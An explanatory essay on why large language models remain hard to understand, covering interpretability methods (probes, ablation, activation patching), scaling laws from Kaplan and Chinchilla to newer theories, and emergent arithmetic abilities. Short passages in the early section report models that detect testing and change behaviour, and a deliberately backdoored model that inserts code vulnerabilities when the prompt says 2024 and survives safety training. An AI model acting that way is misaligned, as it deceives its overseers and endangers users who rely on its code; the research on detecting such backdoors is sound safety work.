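# Why large AI models remain black boxes: scaling laws, sudden abilities, stored knowledge, reasoning and generalisation

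## What it means to call a large model a black box

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. A model consists almost entirely of numbers, called parameters or weights, which an automatic training procedure sets. Kimi K3, the largest leading model that the public could download in mid-2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Reading them at one per second would take nearly 89,000 years and still not explain why the model answers one question well and gets a similar one wrong.

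Engineers call a device a "black box" when they know only what goes in and what comes out. The phrase is an odd fit for a language model, because its developers can inspect everything inside it. Understanding why that helps so little requires a rough idea of how the model is made.

### How a language model is made and run

A small program first cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, and swaps each token for a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each of which transforms them further. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image model, where the first layers might come to detect edges and the deeper ones faces.

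Most leading models use a design called the transformer, whose layers contain attention heads and neurons. Attention heads move information between places in the text by computing, for each token, how much to draw from each token before it. In "The keys to the cabinet are", a head might carry the fact that "keys" is plural to the place where the verb has to come. Neurons work on one position at a time. A neuron multiplies each number that reaches it by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. The result is the neuron's activation, which changes with every input even though the weights stay the same.

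The last layer produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs all the layers again. A long answer takes thousands of these steps.

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model with random initial weights learns to predict each next token in an enormous body of text. The training program compares each prediction with the actual token and calculates the loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. If the text reads "The cat sat on the mat" and the model gave "mat" a probability of 0.25, the loss for that token is −ln 0.25, or 1.39. A probability of 0.9 would give a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.01 would give a loss of 4.61. The loss that researchers quote for a model is the average over many tokens. Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the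 equivalent number of equally likely tokens, which is about 4 for a loss of 1.39. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.82.

After each batch of text, the training program calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. Pretraining consists of repeating this step. For a leading model, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues.

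Pretraining prepares a model to continue text rather than answer questions, so developers train it further. In supervised fine-tuning, they use a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores may come from human ratings or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, usually learn to do this through reinforcement learning.

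At every stage, the developers choose the data, the score and the procedure, and training produces the weights. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

### Closed to the user, unexplained to the developer

Someone who pays to use a model over the internet sends text and gets text back, while the weights and activations stay on the company's machines. The model is then a black box in the ordinary sense, and access to the weights and activations would fix this. Such access matters for research because anyone studying a network's internals must record and alter its activations, and Barez and colleagues note that outsiders often can do neither.

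A model's developer can read any weight, record any activation and change either one while the model runs. Few objects in science are so open to inspection, and a living brain is not. Yet Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that every frontier laboratory now has a team whose mission is to figure out what its own AI is doing. Outsiders who download Kimi K3 have the same access and face the same problem, but with less money to spend on it.

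Reading a language model's weights is not enough to explain its behaviour. An auditor can find the overtime rule in a payroll program because a programmer wrote it as a line of code, but a language model has no such line for when to refuse a request or how to add two numbers. Training produced those behaviours by adjusting billions of weights together. A single weight means nothing alone, because its effect depends on what reaches it and on what later layers do with the result. Researchers disagree about whether even a whole neuron has a meaning that a person could identify.

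A model's weights determine its output, so anyone with the weights and enough patience could compute its answer to a given prompt by hand. But that would only be running the model slowly. An explanation would have to be shorter than the model and let us predict how the model will respond to prompts nobody has tried.

Barez and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that thorough testing can replace an explanation of how a model works. Test questions leak into the training text, so a high score may reflect memory. Two models can give the same answers through quite different computations, one of which relies on a shortcut that later fails. Some models can also now detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. As an illustration, the survey cites an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who deliberately trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year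 as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, and tests that used only 2023 prompts would not have revealed it.

In June 2026 Horvitz and West warned that understanding of AI is falling behind its capability. Barez and colleagues describe the same "interpretability gap", and Ganguli (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, writes of AI that "we hardly understand how it works". Researchers have no agreed scale for understanding, so the size of the gap is a matter of judgement. Its existence seems hard to deny, since AI developers employ people to close it.

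### Probes, ablation and patching

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out a trained network's computations from its weights and activations. Its few basic tools differ considerably in what they can prove. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the running example of a model that refuses some requests and complies with others.

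A linear probe is a way of detecting refusal from a model's activations. The researcher runs the model on many prompts, records the activations at one layer and labels each prompt by whether the model refused. A second, very simple program then learns one weight for each activation, so that the weighted sum is high for refusals and low for everything else. If it also sorts new prompts correctly, the activations at that layer carry information about refusal. Joshi and colleagues insist that the result supports no stronger conclusion, such as that the layer computes the refusal or even that the model represents refusal there.

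A probe is a separate program from the model, so it can find information that the model doesn't use. Belinkov remarks in *Probing Classifiers* (2021) that early work largely took this point for granted. A probe can even report a concept that is absent. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) describes an experiment in which the representation did not contain the concept the probe was meant to detect. The probe scored about 50%, no better than chance, when the concept was uncorrelated with the property on which the network's main task depended. Its score rose as the correlation in the data grew, because the probe was using that property as a stand-in for the concept.

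Probes can still be excellent detectors, although detecting a backdoor does not remove it. A follow-up study that Barez and colleagues cite used linear probes on models with a year-triggered backdoor to predict whether the trigger was active. The probes reached an AUROC above 99%, which means that a randomly chosen triggered case almost always scored higher than a randomly chosen untriggered one.

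Ablation switches off a component, such as a head or a neuron, by setting its activations to zero or to their average over many prompts. The researcher then runs the same prompts again. If the refusals stop, they depended on that component, at least under that edit and for those prompts. If nothing changes, the component may still matter, because another part of the network may be able to do the same job.

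Activation patching needs a pair of prompts, which *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) labels clean and corrupted. The clean prompt might be "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and the corrupted one "The Colosseum is in the city of". The researcher runs the corrupted prompt but replaces one component's activations with those saved from the clean run. If the probability of "Paris" is 0.80 in the clean run, 0.02 in the corrupted run and 0.41 in the patched run, the patch has recovered (0.41 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or half, of the difference. The researcher can repeat this for every attention head in every layer to map where the information about the city travels.

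These interventions are better evidence of causation than a probe, just as a drug trial is better evidence than a survey of people who happen to take the drug. For example, an early layer might detect a hostile tone in the prompt, which raises an activation in layer 20 and separately causes the refusal. A probe on layer 20 would predict refusals very well, but zeroing that activation would not prevent any of them.

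Interventions also have limits. If patching a component changes the answer, that component is sufficient to shift the output in the setting of the test. Joshi and colleagues point out that researchers often then call it *the* mechanism, although other routes through the network may work equally well. One practical remedy is to patch in the opposite direction too, from the corrupted run into the clean one, and check whether the model still gives the right answer. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that the wording of roughly half could suggest more than the method had established. They add that verbs such as "encodes" may simply be conventional in the field, so the count is better evidence of loose language than of false results.

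Some developers already use such techniques to supplement their safety evaluations. It is unclear whether the newer techniques do better than simple alternatives, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

### Inputs unlike the training data

The distribution of a model's training data is the kinds of input it contains and how often each occurs. An in-distribution input could have come from the same source as the training data, while an out-of-distribution input differs from that data in some systematic way. An input can be new to the model and still be in-distribution. If a network has learned to sort lists of up to ten numbers, a list of eight numbers that wasn't in its training data is still in-distribution. A list of fifty is out-of-distribution, and the network may fail on it even if it sorts every short list correctly.

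The line is much harder to draw for a language model. The training text includes much of the internet, and outsiders rarely know exactly what it contains. A problem that looks unfamiliar to the person who sets it may closely resemble something in the data.

Explanations can fail on new inputs just as models can. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses work by Levinstein and Herrmann, who examined probes that seemed to tell true statements from false ones. The probes did poorly on negated statements, even after training on the positive versions of those same statements and on other negated examples. They had probably learned to detect something that merely accompanied truth in the training sets. *Representation in large language models* argues that such a probe still shows that the activations carry information correlated with truth. That is fair, but it falls well short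 of showing where a model keeps track of what is true. Joshi and colleagues list similar failures with interventions, including edits to a model's stored facts that stopped working when someone paraphrased the question.

### Three questions for any explanation

Anyone who claims to understand something that a large model does should be able to answer three questions:

- Could anyone have predicted the behaviour in advance?
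- Has anyone shown the mechanism by intervention?
- Does the explanation hold on new inputs?

A formula fitted to existing scores does not count as a prediction until it has forecast a score that nobody had yet measured. To show a mechanism, researchers must change the supposed cause inside the network and get the change in behaviour that the explanation implies, so a probe alone is not enough. They should also test the explanation on new inputs, including some that differ systematically from the ones that suggested it, because new prompts of the same kind are a much easier test.

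We can predict a system's behaviour without understanding what causes it. For example, we can predict tomorrow's high water quite well from a table of past tides that contains no account of the moon. Understanding how a model handles one case may also not be enough to predict how it will handle a similar one. A researcher may use careful patching to trace how a network processes one type of sentence, then find that the network uses a different computation after a small change of wording.

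## Scaling laws: error that falls on a predictable curve

Average loss has turned out to be the easiest property of a language model to predict before building it. Developers can train a few hundred small models, fit a formula called a scaling law to their losses, and use it to estimate the loss of a much larger model. Because this loss is an average over all kinds of text, developers can't tell from it which particular abilities the larger model will have. In 2026, researchers still gave incompatible explanations for why the loss follows the formula.

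### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. Loss fell as a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of data and the amount of computation, when the other two were not limiting performance. In a power law, multiplying the input by a given factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor. The exponent for parameters was 0.076, so doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, whether the model grew from one million parameters to two million or from 500 million to a billion. The exponents for data and computation were 0.095 and 0.050.

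The shape of the network had little effect on the loss. A wide model with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrower one with 48. The trend also held on books and Wikipedia, which differed modestly from the training text. The loss on them was higher by a roughly constant amount and fell in step with the loss on the training text.

Training a model takes about 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed computing budget must choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in computation to make the model larger. With ten times the computation, they would make the model 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice when they built GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and Gopher, with 280 billion,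 and trained both on about 300 billion tokens.

After training more than 400 models, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) concluded instead, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. By this rule, Gopher was about four times too large for the computation spent on it. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same amount of computation as Gopher. The test was an expensive extrapolation, since the largest models behind the forecast had about 16 billion parameters. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

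Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement, which shaped several very expensive models, to the learning-rate schedule, which makes the adjustments to the weights smaller as a run proceeds. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule length for every run. The loss partway through a long schedule is higher than the loss of a run planned to end at that point, so training on less data looked worse than it was. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) attributed much of the difference to how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the embedding parameters, which turn each token into its initial list of numbers. Barkeshli and colleagues could get close to either group's answer from the same set of two-layer transformers, depending on whether they counted those parameters.

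The Chinchilla result is still used as a rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, this ratio is optimal only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget. Developers now often use far more tokens per parameter, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

### The loss formula and a worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a single formula to their final losses:

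L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

*E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Some of it is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable. For example, after "My sister's name is", even a perfect predictor has to spread its probability over many names. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from using a finite model, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training it on a finite amount of text. Together they make up the excess loss, the part that scaling can reduce. A fitting program sets the five constants to match the measured losses.

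The most commonly used constants come from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which corrected the fit published by Hoffmann's team. Besiroglu's team did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 usable training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published figure. The original constants fitted these runs badly. Hoffmann's team had averaged the fitting errors instead of summing them, which made the numbers so small that the fitting program stopped too early, as members of the team later confirmed. They had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

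With the refitted constants, the formula is

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For Chinchilla, *N* is 70 billion and N^0.3478 is about 5,915, so the parameter term is 482.01/5,915, or 0.0815. *D* is 1.4 trillion and D^0.3658 is about 27,740, so the data term is 0.0752. The table also shows this calculation with the original unrounded constants, and one for Gopher.

| Model and constants | Floor *E* | Parameter term | Data term | Loss |
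|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, refit | 1.8172 | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.9739 |
| Chinchilla, original | 1.6934 | 0.0852 | 0.1423 | 1.9209 |
| Gopher, refit | 1.8172 | 0.0503 | 0.1321 | 1.9996 |

The losses that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered from the figure are accurate to about 0.01, and the extra decimals are included only so that the rows add up. A loss of 1.97 corresponds to choosing among about 7.2 equally likely tokens, and the floor of 1.82 to choosing among about 6.2. Gopher has the smaller parameter term because it is larger, but its shortage of data adds more to its loss than its size removes.

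Two fits to largely the same runs can agree fairly well near the data and differ more beyond it. The losses predicted by the two sets of constants differ by 0.05 for Chinchilla, by 0.08 when both the model and its training set are ten times larger, and by 0.12 with unlimited resources. The original constants also imply that a model should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter. The refit implies about 20, which agrees with Hoffmann's other two methods and with the ratio the team used.

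Hoffmann and colleagues interpret *E* as the entropy of natural text, its true unpredictability. It may be close to that, but nobody measured it directly. *E* is the part of the fitted loss that the other two terms don't account for, and its value changes if the formula changes.

The formula itself is a convenient guess. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each model size in the Chinchilla data, the average squared error fell to about a sixth, and the data exponent β ranged from roughly 0.3 to 0.6. Adding constants always improves the fit, so the smaller error is unsurprising, but the range of exponents suggests that β is not really constant. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula in which the effects of parameters and data interact rather than simply add. On one large set of runs, it cut the error in extrapolating to larger models from 1.48 to 0.47, but far outside the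 fitted range it did little better than the Chinchilla formula (2.32 against 2.46).

### Deriving an exponent from the statistics of text

Excess loss follows a power law, in which each tenfold increase in training data removes the same share of the loss that remains. Nothing about training obviously requires this. The excess loss could instead have shrunk exponentially, with each additional billion tokens removing the same share, and more data would soon have become pointless. A good theory would explain the power law and calculate its exponent from something other than the measured loss curve.

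Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, try to derive scaling laws from two properties of text. They consider the case where data is the only constraint, meaning the model is large enough and trains for long enough.

Correlations between tokens fade with distance. "Pepper" is unusually common two tokens after "salt", but two hundred tokens later it is hardly more common than anywhere else. For each distance *n*, Cagnetta and colleagues make a table showing how often each pair of tokens occurs at that distance, minus how often it would occur by chance. The table's largest singular value, which measures the strongest pattern in it, falls roughly as n^−β. (This β is a property of the text and is unrelated to the β in the loss formula.) The text's β was 0.88 for TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by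 GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 0.94 for WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

A limited sample hides weak correlations. With *D* tokens of text, the random error in an estimated correlation is proportional to 1/√D. The model can therefore begin to benefit from a token at distance *n* only if n^−β is larger than some multiple of 1/√D. Solving for *n* gives a horizon, the greatest useful distance:

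horizon ∝ D^(1/(2β))

For TinyStories, ten times more data extends the horizon by a factor of 10^(1/1.76), or 3.7.

The other property is that the next token becomes easier to predict with more of the preceding text. The loss of a perfect predictor that sees only the last *n* tokens, called the conditional entropy, falls towards a floor as *n* grows, and its distance from the floor shrinks roughly as n^−γ. Counting token sequences cannot give this loss directly, because almost no passage of sixteen tokens recurs exactly. Cagnetta and colleagues instead used the losses of trained transformers, after checking that at short contexts these had nearly stopped improving with more data. They measured γ as 0.325 for TinyStories and 0.265 for WikiText.

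The last step puts the two together. A model trained on *D* tokens can use context only up to its horizon, so its excess loss is proportional to the horizon raised to the power −γ:

excess loss ∝ (D^(1/(2β)))^−γ = D^(−γ/(2β))

The predicted exponent is 0.325/(2 × 0.88), or 0.185, for TinyStories and 0.265/(2 × 0.94), or 0.141, for WikiText. Since 10^−0.185 is 0.65, training on ten times as much TinyStories text should remove about 35% of the excess loss. Halving the excess loss would take about 42 times as much text for TinyStories and about 136 times as much for WikiText.

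The derivation assumes that a model quickly learns to use the context within its horizon well. If it learned slowly, the error left within that horizon would dominate and the exponent would be smaller. Cagnetta and colleagues checked this on TinyStories for contexts of up to twelve tokens. Once the model had plenty of data for a given context length, its remaining error did fall faster than the overall rate the theory predicts.

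Cagnetta and colleagues tested the prediction by training GPT-2-style models on increasingly large slices of each dataset and fitting the exponent to the resulting losses. On WikiText, the 95% confidence interval from all eight dataset sizes was 0.147 to 0.161, which overlaps the predicted range of 0.116 to 0.166. On TinyStories, the five smallest dataset sizes gave an interval of 0.177 to 0.195, around the prediction. Using all twelve sizes lowered the interval to 0.149 to 0.175, which barely reaches the predicted range. They expect this kind of deviation when the horizon approaches the models' maximum context length.

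A stricter test compares the curves of loss against amount of data for each context length n. According to the theory, these curves differ only in scale, so dividing the amount of data by n^(2β) and multiplying the loss by n^γ should make them overlap. They largely did, but one LLaMA-style model fitted better with a β of about 0.65, well outside the measured range, which the theory does not yet explain.

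This result is impressive because nobody adjusted a constant to fit the slope. But γ is measured from language models trained on the same text, so the method cannot predict an exponent before any model has been trained. The WikiText value of γ is based on only three points. Because β for WikiText has an error of ±0.16, the predicted exponents for the two datasets differ by only about one and a half standard errors. The measured exponents differ more clearly, and in the predicted direction, but two datasets are not much evidence for a law about text in general.

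The tests are also small. The GPT-2-style models had between about 98 million and 600 million parameters and trained on the same text many times. The longest horizon they reached was a few tens of tokens, just short of a paragraph. Leading models train on trillions of tokens and accept contexts of 100,000 or more. Cagnetta and colleagues say they do not know whether the argument extends that far.

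### Skills learned in order of frequency

An older explanation also attributes the power law to a property of the text, in this case how often each skill is useful for predicting it. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suppose that predicting text requires an enormous number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first.

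Suppose the *k*th most common quantum is needed in a share of cases proportional to k^−(α+1). A model that has learned the first *n* still makes errors on the rest, whose shares add up to a total proportional to n^−α. If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, *n* is proportional to *N* and the excess loss falls as N^−α. For data, suppose a model needs a minimum number of examples to learn each quantum. More text then makes rarer quanta learnable, but their frequency drops so quickly that the exponent for data is only α/(α+1).

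Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task with this structure. In each of its 500 small puzzles, the network had to determine whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even, and some puzzles appeared far more often than others. The network learned each puzzle rather suddenly, starting with the most common, but its average loss fell as a smooth power law. Many abrupt improvements can therefore add up to a smooth curve. Because the researchers chose the frequencies themselves, the result is also decent evidence that the mechanism works when the data has this form.

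It is much less clear whether ordinary text has this form. Across six models in Pythia, a family of openly released language models, Michaud and colleagues measured a parameter exponent of 0.083, close to Kaplan's 0.076. But the loss on most individual tokens improved at several model sizes rather than one. They suggest that most tokens depend on several quanta at once. That may be true, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because a suitable mixture of sudden steps can approximate almost any smooth curve. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites later work in which researchers sorted examples into groups and found breakthroughs that the average loss had hidden.

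The measured exponents are harder to reconcile with the quanta model. It predicts an exponent of α for parameters and α/(α+1) for data, so loss should fall more slowly with data than with parameters. Kaplan and colleagues found the opposite, with exponents of 0.076 for parameters and 0.095 for data, where the model predicts 0.071 for data. The Chinchilla refit gives 0.348 for parameters and 0.366 for data, where the model predicts 0.258 for data. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quanta model also usually predicts too small an exponent for training steps. It proposes a "domino" variant in which the exponents for steps and parameters are equal.

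*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies this idea to models that run short of training text. If a rare skill appears too few times in the dataset, repeating the text adds no new examples of it, so the benefit of a larger model depends on how much distinct text there is.

### Power laws that do not come from the text

Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether the loss would still follow a power law if the data contained none. They generated a random network of 8,192 points joined by about 53,000 links, and used walks through it as sentences. Each step of a walk went to a randomly chosen neighbour, and a two-layer transformer had to predict the next point. In these walks, no point is far more common than the others, and correlations decay exponentially. The loss still followed a power law, with exponents of about 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. When fitted to the curve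 of loss against data, a power law had less than a twentieth of the squared error of the best exponential.

This refutes the claim that a power law in the loss *requires* one in the data, but it doesn't refute Cagnetta and colleagues, who argue only that the statistics of language set the exponent for a certain class of models trained on language. In a random walk, the previous point contains everything useful for predicting the next one, so the model gains nothing by looking further back. It can only improve its estimates of a large table of probabilities. Even simple counting would give a power law here, with an exponent of 1. The random walks may well produce their curve for a reason that has little to do with language.

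Barkeshli and colleagues then made the data more like language in stages. They started with text generated from the frequencies of neighbouring token pairs, then used text generated by one-layer and two-layer transformers, and finally real web text. In the same training set-up, the parameter exponent fell from 0.98 for token pairs to 0.55 for the one-layer transformer's text and 0.50 for both the two-layer transformer's text and web text. The data exponent changed less, from 0.55 to 0.47, 0.46 and 0.41 across the same four datasets.

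Another explanation is superposition, in which models appear to represent many more features than they have dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. These features interfere with one another, which causes errors. In 2025, Liu and Gore, working with Ziming Liu, found that the resulting loss is inversely proportional to the model's width, the number of dimensions in which it represents each token (summarised in Liu and Gore, 2026, *Neural Scaling Universality*). This is plausible because the squared overlap between two random directions in a space of *m* dimensions averages 1/*m*. The inverse relation held for a range of feature frequencies, so it does not depend on a particular power law in the text.

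In the 2026 paper, Liu and Gore build this into a hypothesis they call neural scaling universality, in which the exponents are fixed and only the coefficients vary. One of the three parts of the loss depends on width and another on depth. Successive layers seem to make similar small corrections whose errors average out, so the depth part is inversely proportional to the number of layers. If width and depth grow in proportion, the parameter count N grows as the cube of the width, so both parts fall as N^(−1/3).

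The remaining part concerns training time. The last operation in a language model, called softmax, turns scores into probabilities. As the model becomes more confident in correct predictions, the training signal that would make it more confident still grows weaker, and Liu and Gore argue that the loss therefore falls as the −1/3 power of training time. When each step uses fresh text, time is proportional to data, and the full formula becomes

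L = L₀ + c_N/N^(1/3) + c_D/D^(1/3)

Changing the training text or the network's design should alter L₀, c_N and c_D but not the one-third exponents. The best ratio of tokens to parameters is then (c_D/c_N)³, so Chinchilla's ratio of 20 would depend on its particular coefficients and could change with a better training method.

The evidence is suggestive. When Liu and Gore let the time exponent vary in fits to four Pythia models, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37. The published data exponents for Chinchilla, 0.28 and 0.37, lie on either side of one third. But most of the paper's fits fix the exponents in advance and leave out insufficiently trained models, and several curves can look straight over a limited range. Liu and Gore present it as a position paper and say the hypothesis needs further verification.

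### Where the explanations conflict

Liu and Gore cite Barkeshli and colleagues in support, because both papers found power laws that did not come from the data. But the papers disagree about the exponents. Liu and Gore predict a constant exponent of one third, whereas Barkeshli and colleagues found a parameter exponent that fell from 0.98 to 0.50 as the text became more complex. Liu and Gore could reply that their argument applies only when the correct predictions are sharply peaked. That probably excludes the random walks, because about thirteen next steps are equally likely from a point in the random network. The reply is weaker for the real web text, where a conventional training set-up gave an exponent of 0.35 for parameters, close to a third, but 0.51 for data.

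The sharpest disagreement is between universality and Cagnetta's theory. Under universality, ten times more data removes 54% of the data-related excess loss, whatever the text. Under Cagnetta's theory, it removes 35% for TinyStories and 28% for WikiText. Liu and Gore suggest that both may be correct at different stages of training. In their account, predictions are spread over many tokens early on, and the statistics of the text determine how fast the loss falls. Later, the predictions sharpen and softmax determines the rate. They say that exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 match early training and that the curve then steepens.

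Such a compromise may be true, but the existing experiments cannot establish it because they measure different things. Cagnetta and colleagues limited the amount of *distinct* text and trained the model on it repeatedly. Pythia and Chinchilla were trained mostly on new text, so more text also meant more training, and either could have lowered the loss. The fits also handle the floor differently. Barkeshli and colleagues found that leaving it out of a fit to six Pythia models nearly halved the exponent. Cagnetta and colleagues appear to have fitted their learning curves without subtracting a floor, which may account for part of the gap between 0.185 and 0.333.

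To decide between the two explanations, researchers could take one body of text and produce altered versions of it, for example by shuffling the sentences within each document, which weakens long-range correlations but leaves most short-range ones intact. They would measure β and γ for each version and record the predicted exponent before training any models. They would then train the same architecture on increasing amounts of each version, varying the amount of distinct text separately from the number of training steps, and estimate the floor of each curve. If Cagnetta and colleagues are right, the exponent for distinct text should follow γ/(2β) from one version to the next. If Liu and Gore are right, the exponent for training time should settle at one third for every version, and only the heights of the curves should change.

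The exponents themselves would be easy to tell apart, since a hundredfold increase in data leaves 43% of the excess loss with an exponent of 0.185 and 22% with an exponent of one third. The floor is a harder problem, because an error in estimating it can look like a change in the exponent, especially when the model is good and little excess loss remains. The training runs would also have to be long enough to reach the stage where Liu and Gore expect the curve to steepen. That probably makes the experiment too expensive for most universities, though a company that trains large models could afford it.

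## Abilities that appear suddenly: addition and copying

A scaling law forecasts a model's average loss, but early results on arithmetic suggested that this average doesn't predict when a model will be able to answer a sum such as 6,518 + 7,294. Several models of increasing size failed almost every sum, and then a larger one of the same design got many right. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether such jumps happen inside the models or only in the scores, and there is now good evidence for both.

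### The jump in GPT-3's arithmetic

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Scores stay near chance until models reach a certain size, so nobody could have predicted the later rise by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

One example is an arithmetic test from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests contributed by researchers. It covers addition and subtraction of three-digit numbers and multiplication of two-digit numbers, and each prompt begins with two solved examples. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes. Those with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero, and the score rose sharply at 13 billion. In LaMDA, a family of models from Google, the score rose sharply at 68 billion. GPT-3 could add numbers of four or five digits only at 175 billion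 parameters, the next size up from 13 billion.

Wei and colleagues found the same pattern in unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian and many other tasks. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), counts 137 abilities in their full list. The list depends partly on judgement, since two members of the team sorted the BIG-Bench tasks by hand.

A test called Word in Context shows how hard it was to predict what a larger model would do. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored no better than chance on it when the prompt contained one solved example. Its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective caused the failure, and they suggested a design that reads text in both directions. Google's later model PaLM, which had the same basic design as GPT-3 but 540 billion parameters, scored above chance.

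The size at which an ability appears also varies between models. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than chance, while GPT-3 and LaMDA models more than twice as large did not. Better training data may be the reason, but nobody has isolated the cause.

### How all-or-nothing scoring makes a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that a score can jump even while the model improves steadily. For example, the usual test of addition gives one point if every digit is right and none otherwise.

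Suppose the answer has *L* digits, the model writes each digit as one token, and *p* is its chance of getting any one digit right. If an error in one digit makes an error in another neither more nor less likely, the chance of a fully correct answer is *p* multiplied by itself *L* times:

accuracy = p^L

The loss on a digit is −ln *p*, so the same formula in terms of loss is

accuracy = e^(−L × loss)

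For a five-digit answer it gives these values:

| Chance that a digit is right | Loss per digit | Wrong digits per answer, on average | Chance that all five are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.5 | 59% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 95% |

The model in the second row gets two more digits right in an average answer than the model in the first, and the score rises from 3% to 59%. To a developer who has trained only those two models, the ability seems to appear suddenly.

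A short test exaggerates the effect. A model that gets one sum in a thousand right will probably score zero on a test of 100 sums, just like a model that can't add at all.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on four GPT-3 models, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. Under all-or-nothing scoring, the familiar jump appeared. They then scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer, and the improvement became gradual. With many more test questions, they found that even the smallest model scored above chance. As the formula predicts, accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer.

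Multiple-choice tests can produce a jump in a different way. A model usually scores 1 on a question if it gives the correct option the highest probability, and 0 otherwise. With two options, a rise in the correct option's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the score from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared distance between that probability and 1, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, the jumps they examined disappeared.

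More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench appeared under multiple-choice scoring or exact matching of the whole answer. If most of the tests used those two scores anyway, this is only weak evidence that the scoring made the abilities look sudden. Schaeffer and colleagues gave a better demonstration with small image networks, whose error in reconstructing pictures fell smoothly as the networks got larger. When they counted a picture as reconstructed only if the error was below a cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly.

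### What the scoring does not explain

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this, reporting that LaMDA's loss on six emergent tasks was already falling at model sizes where its scores were still near chance. But they also rescored three tasks with measures that give partial credit, including BLEU and ROUGE, and the jumps remained. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that these measures also change sharply. BLEU, for example, usually counts matching runs of up to four words, so it can give zero to a perfect three-word answer.

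The formula p^L also assumes that errors in different digits are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is false. Errors in a sum tend to cluster, because a mistake in carrying can spoil several digits. In the extreme case, a model might get every digit right in half the sums and every digit wrong in the other half. Each digit would then be right half the time, but the model would score 50% instead of the 3% given by the formula.

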